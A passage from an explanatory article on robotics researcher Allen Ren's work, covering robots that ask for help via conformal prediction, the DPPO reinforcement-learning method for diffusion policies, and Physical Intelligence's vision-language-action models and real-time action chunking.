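where f(y) is the model's confidence in the answer and Rel is how relevant the model considers the view, from 0 to 1. A blank wall has a relevance near 0, so every answer scores close to 0 and none drops out. Suppose the robot then sees the dishwasher, with a relevance of 0.9, and the model gives 0.95 to "open" and 0.05 to "closed". "Open" scores −0.045 and "closed" scores −0.855. If the threshold lies between them, "closed" drops out for good, and the robot stops because one answer remains. KnowNo's rule for multi-step tasks supplies the threshold, so the guarantee covers the whole search.

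The team built a set of 500 questions about 267 scanned indoor scenes, using 300 for calibration and 200 for testing. The calibrated rule did much better than stopping when the model's raw answers looked certain. Exploring with the model's advice also took fewer steps to find answers than exploring without it, and the difference was clearest after 20% to 30% of the allowed time.

However, even with all the allowed time, the robot answered only about 60% of the questions correctly. In most of the failures, the robot was looking at the right object but the model gave a wrong answer. Fine-tuning the model on 300 of the questions raised success on the other 200 from 56.2% to 68.1%. In KnowNo, calibration can make up for a weak model because a person supplies the missing answer. It can't do so here, because this robot has to guess when time runs out with several answers left, and the guarantee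 doesn't cover the guess.

The team also couldn't use GPT-4V, the strongest vision-language model at the time, because the method needs the probability of each answer and GPT-4V didn't provide it. KnowNo has the same requirement, so both methods are limited to models whose developers make these probabilities available.

### Reception and other DeepMind papers

Ren and colleagues presented KnowNo at the Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL) in November 2023, where it was selected for a talk and won the Best Student Paper Award. Ren's website links to coverage by Princeton and MIT Technology Review. Ren told Princeton Engineering that the robot should "ask for enough help such that we reach the level of success" the user wants, while needing as little help as possible. Majumdar emphasized safety, saying that a robot that blindly follows a language model's plans could act in an "unsafe or untrustworthy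 manner".

In *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction*, Wang, He and Kantaros (2024) credited KnowNo as the first demonstration of how conformal prediction can determine when a robot needs a user's help, and extended the method to teams of robots. Treating a team as one robot makes the number of possible joint actions very large, so they gave each robot its own list of options. This also shows the user which robot needs help.

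Ren's time at DeepMind also led to two papers in which he played a much smaller part. *How to Prompt Your Robot* (2024) is about writing prompts that get a language model to produce code for manipulation skills, and Ren was fifth of fifteen authors. *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control* (2024) has fifty authors, and Ren is in a long alphabetical section in the middle, so his position doesn't show what he contributed. Some of his DeepMind colleagues later worked with him at Physical Intelligence.

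## What did Ren work on at the end of the doctorate and at Physical Intelligence?

KnowNo could correct a robot's plan by asking a person, but it couldn't help with clumsy movements, which Ren turned to in 2024. In *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization*, Ren, Lidard and colleagues (2024) introduced DPPO, a method that uses reinforcement learning to improve a "diffusion policy", a kind of policy that usually learns by copying people. Ren was the first of nine authors, who came from Princeton, MIT, Carnegie Mellon and the Toyota Research Institute.

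### Improving a policy that starts from noise

A diffusion policy works much like programs that generate pictures from text. It starts with random numbers and removes noise in up to 100 steps, until they form a short sequence of movements called an action chunk. At each step, a network trained on demonstrations estimates the remaining noise. Diffusion policies suit human demonstrations, which often contain several good ways of doing the same thing. If some people steer left around an obstacle and others steer right, a diffusion policy can reproduce both routes. The simpler and more common Gaussian policy computes one movement and adds random variation around it, so it can't represent two separate routes.

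Copying has limits, however, because demonstrations may be clumsy or leave out situations that the robot will meet. Reinforcement learning can go further. A widely used family of methods, called policy gradients, makes an action more probable if it led to a good score and less probable if it led to a bad one:

∇J = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · rₜ ]

J is the expected total score, sₜ the situation at time t, aₜ the action, and rₜ the score the robot collects from then on. ∇ stands for the direction in which to adjust the network. The formula needs π(aₜ | sₜ), the probability of choosing that action in that situation. A diffusion policy doesn't supply this probability, because many different paths through the noise can end in the same action.

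Each denoising step has a known probability, though, because the program draws the next version of the action from a bell curve whose center the network computes. DPPO therefore treats every denoising step as a separate decision. In place of log π(aₜ | sₜ), it uses a term log π(aₜᵏ | aₜᵏ⁺¹, sₜ) for each step, where k counts down to 0 at the finished action. The score arrives only after the robot has moved, and DPPO applies it to all the steps that produced the movement, giving less weight to the early, noisier ones.

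Other researchers had trained image generators in a similar way. Psenka and colleagues had even derived policy gradients for diffusion policies, but expected them to work badly because the chain of decisions becomes so long. A task with 50 chunks and 20 denoising steps per chunk has 1,000 decisions to adjust instead of 50.

Ren and colleagues made the longer problem manageable partly by retraining only some of the policy's denoising steps. In one set of tests, they retrained the last ten of 20. They also kept a minimum amount of randomness in each step so that the robot would keep trying new movements. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard policy-gradient method, to limit how far one update could change the policy.

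The team compared DPPO with six other ways of applying reinforcement learning to diffusion policies. DPPO did best overall on four simulated manipulation tasks. Its advantage was clearest on Transport, the hardest task, which needs two arms. Given the exact state of the scene, DPPO succeeded in more than 90% of attempts at Transport. With only camera images, it succeeded more than half the time, while the Gaussian policy never succeeded.

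In the most informative test, a real robot arm had to attach one leg to a piece of furniture, a task the policies had learned entirely in simulation, starting from 50 human demonstrations. DPPO succeeded in 16 of 20 real attempts (80%). The Gaussian policy had reached 88% in simulation but failed every time on the real arm, where its movements were jittery. A Gaussian policy trained to stay close to the demonstrations reached 53% in simulation and 50% on the real arm. With only 20 trials, luck could explain part of the difference between 80% and 50%, but the difference between 80% and zero is too large to be due to luck.

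Ren and colleagues looked for the reason in a simpler simulated task, in which an arm had to cross a table without hitting obstacles. DPPO tried new movements mostly near the routes people had demonstrated, while the Gaussian policy's attempts were more scattered. When the team added noise to the robot's actions, DPPO kept learning as long as it used at least four denoising steps, but the Gaussian policy collapsed. This robustness fits the furniture result, since a real arm never moves exactly as the simulator predicts.

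Staying near the demonstrations helps only if they are good. DPPO was no better than a Gaussian policy when training started from scratch, and it did slightly worse on one version of a lamp-assembly task. In a simulated running task, methods that reused their demonstration data during training needed much less practice than DPPO. Unlike the 2020 mug policy, DPPO also gives no bound on failures in new environments, so the evidence for it is experimental.

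The stay at NVIDIA had begun by autumn 2024, when Ren's website listed it. In *Thinking Forward and Backward* (2024), Ren, Majumdar and Brian Ichter found that language models plan worse when they work backward from a goal. Letting the models swap the goal and the starting point, and then choose among plans made in both directions, raised success by 4% to 24% over planning forward only. Ren was also second of three authors, with Asher Hancock and Majumdar, on a 2024 paper about making vision-language-action models (VLAs) less sensitive to visual changes. VLAs are large models that take camera images and an instruction and output robot movements. Physical Intelligence builds such models.

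### The move to Physical Intelligence

DPPO, published in September 2024, gives only Princeton as Ren's affiliation. In April 2025, *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025), which presents a model for household robots, listed Ren as an author under Physical Intelligence's name. "Allen Ren" is also on the company's team list, on a web page whose newest item dates from March 3, 2026. The latest record is *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), from April 2026, which also lists Ren as an author. These records don't show exactly when Ren started at the company or whether Ren was still there at the end of 2026.

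The company builds robot foundation models, which are trained on data from many robots and tasks and meant to be adapted to new ones. It was founded in 2024 and has raised more than $1 billion, according to *General-purpose AI for the physical world*, a company profile on the jobs site Welcome to the Jungle. Its investors include OpenAI and Jeff Bezos. The company released its first model, π0, in October 2024 and made the weights and code public the following February.

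Ichter, Ren's co-author on backward planning, co-founded Physical Intelligence. Quan Vuong, who had worked with Ren on both smaller DeepMind papers, helped develop π0, according to AI Engineer's speaker page.

### Unfamiliar homes and learning from practice

Training a VLA starts with a model that has learned to connect images and text from the web. The company's researchers then train it on recordings of robots at work. In recent versions, a smaller network called the action expert produces the movements. It uses flow matching, a method closely related to diffusion that also turns noise into an action chunk over several steps.

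π0.5 addressed the problem of unfamiliar places, as Ren's Princeton work had. The team collected about 400 hours of data from mobile robots doing chores in around 100 homes. This made up only a small part of the training. In the first phase, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, such as robots fixed to tables, and pictures and text from the web. In mock homes it hadn't trained in, a model trained on 104 locations did about as well as one that had trained on data from those same test homes. The full model also did well in three real homes, at jobs such as putting dishes in a sink.

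That is strong evidence of generalization, but of a different kind from the Princeton guarantees. The team measured how much of each task the robot completed, with ten trials per task, and did not calculate a bound on its performance in a new home. Three real homes are also too few to show how often the robot would fail in other homes.

*π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes RECAP, a method for improving robots through practice. A VLA attempts a task many times, while people mark each attempt as a success or a failure and sometimes take over to correct a mistake. A second model learns to estimate how many steps remain until success. The team uses these estimates to label each action "positive" or "negative", depending on whether it helped, and trains the VLA on all of them. When the robot works on its own, the program prompts the VLA for "positive" actions.

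Practice on real robots more than doubled successful tasks per hour in espresso making and in folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. In one demonstration the robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight. RECAP still depends on people to judge attempts and reset the scene. It also labels every human correction as positive, although Amin and colleagues acknowledge that even expert operators don't correct consistently. KnowNo had similarly assumed that the person answering the robot's questions would answer correctly.

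The team compared RECAP with a PPO method related to DPPO on folding T-shirts and shorts, and the PPO method performed far worse. This wasn't a direct test of DPPO, because the team calculated probabilities differently and trained on a fixed batch of data. But it does point to a practical weakness in DPPO, which collects new attempts after every round of updates. This is fast with many simulators running in parallel but slow with real robots. Amin and colleagues, including Ren, nevertheless call reinforcement learning for VLAs "perhaps the most direct path" to performance good enough for real use.

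π0.7 went back to the problem of learning from mixed data. Ai and colleagues included failed and clumsy attempts in training, but labeled each one with details such as its speed and a quality score from 1 to 5. They could then ask the model for fast, high-quality work. One result was that a robot with no laundry-folding data of its own folded a T-shirt about as well as expert human operators did on their first tries with that robot.

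These papers have long, roughly alphabetical author lists (87 names for π0.7), so Ren's position on them doesn't indicate his role. The contributions sections list him under data annotation, policy training and research, and writing for π0.5, and under policy training and research, the software infrastructure for policies, and writing for π*0.6. The training and research groups had 19 and 25 members respectively, so these sections show what kind of work Ren did but not how much of it was his. Ren is also the seventh author of a 2025 paper about "knowledge insulation", a training method that both π*0.6 and π0.7 use. The method lets the action expert use what the main model computes, but prevents the expert's training errors from altering the main model.

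### Planning the next movement during the last one

Ren had a more prominent place on a paper about the delay in computing a robot's actions. A VLA with billions of parameters may take more than a tenth of a second to compute an action chunk, while the company's robots need 50 commands a second. If the robot waits for each new chunk, it pauses visibly between them. If it computes the next chunk while still moving, the new chunk may not fit the movement already under way, and the arm jerks.

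Kevin Black, Manuel Galliker and Sergey Levine had published a solution called real-time chunking in June 2025. The robot begins computing the next chunk early and treats the actions it will carry out in the meantime as fixed. It then fills in the rest of the new chunk to continue from those actions, much as photo software fills in a missing part of a picture. This takes extra calculation at every denoising step, which adds to the delay the method is supposed to hide.

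In *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, Black, Ren and colleagues (2025) moved the extra work into training. Ren was second of four authors, with Michael Equi and Levine. A VLA normally learns by removing noise from recorded action chunks. The team picked a random delay of d commands, left the first d actions of the chunk free of noise, and scored the model only on the rest. The model therefore learns

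p(A_d, …, A_{H−1} | o, A_0, …, A_{d−1})

where A_0 to A_{H−1} are the H actions in the chunk and o is what the robot senses. In other words, it learns how to continue a movement that has already begun. On the working robot, the first d actions come from the previous chunk. The change takes only a few lines of code and leaves the robot's control software as it was.

The team first tested this in Kinetix, a set of simulated physics tasks, with chunks of eight actions and 2,048 trials for each delay. The new method solved more tasks than the old one at delays of two or more steps, and the gap grew with the delay. It did very slightly worse at delays of zero and one. Black and colleagues think this is because training often supplies the first actions of a chunk, so the model gets less practice at producing them.

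They then used the π0.6 model to build cardboard boxes and make espresso on real robots, two of the tasks from the π*0.6 paper. The model ran on a remote server, and the average delay was 108 milliseconds (about five commands) with the new method and 135 milliseconds (about seven) with the old one. Both methods were clearly faster than waiting for each chunk. They had about the same success rate and took about the same time, but the new method needed less computation. The paper's introduction overstates this result by describing it as improved performance.

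Chunk length may explain why the advantage in simulation didn't carry over. In Kinetix, a delay of four steps covered half of each eight-action chunk. π0.5 used chunks of 50 actions, and if π0.6 used chunks of similar length, a delay of five to seven steps covered only a small part of each. The new method might matter more with larger models or slower connections, where delays are longer.

The new method is also less flexible because it uses only the actions that the robot will carry out during the delay, while the old one can also use later actions from the previous chunk as a loose guide. Engineers must decide during training which delays to prepare for. For the real-robot tests, training covered delays of up to ten commands, or 200 milliseconds.
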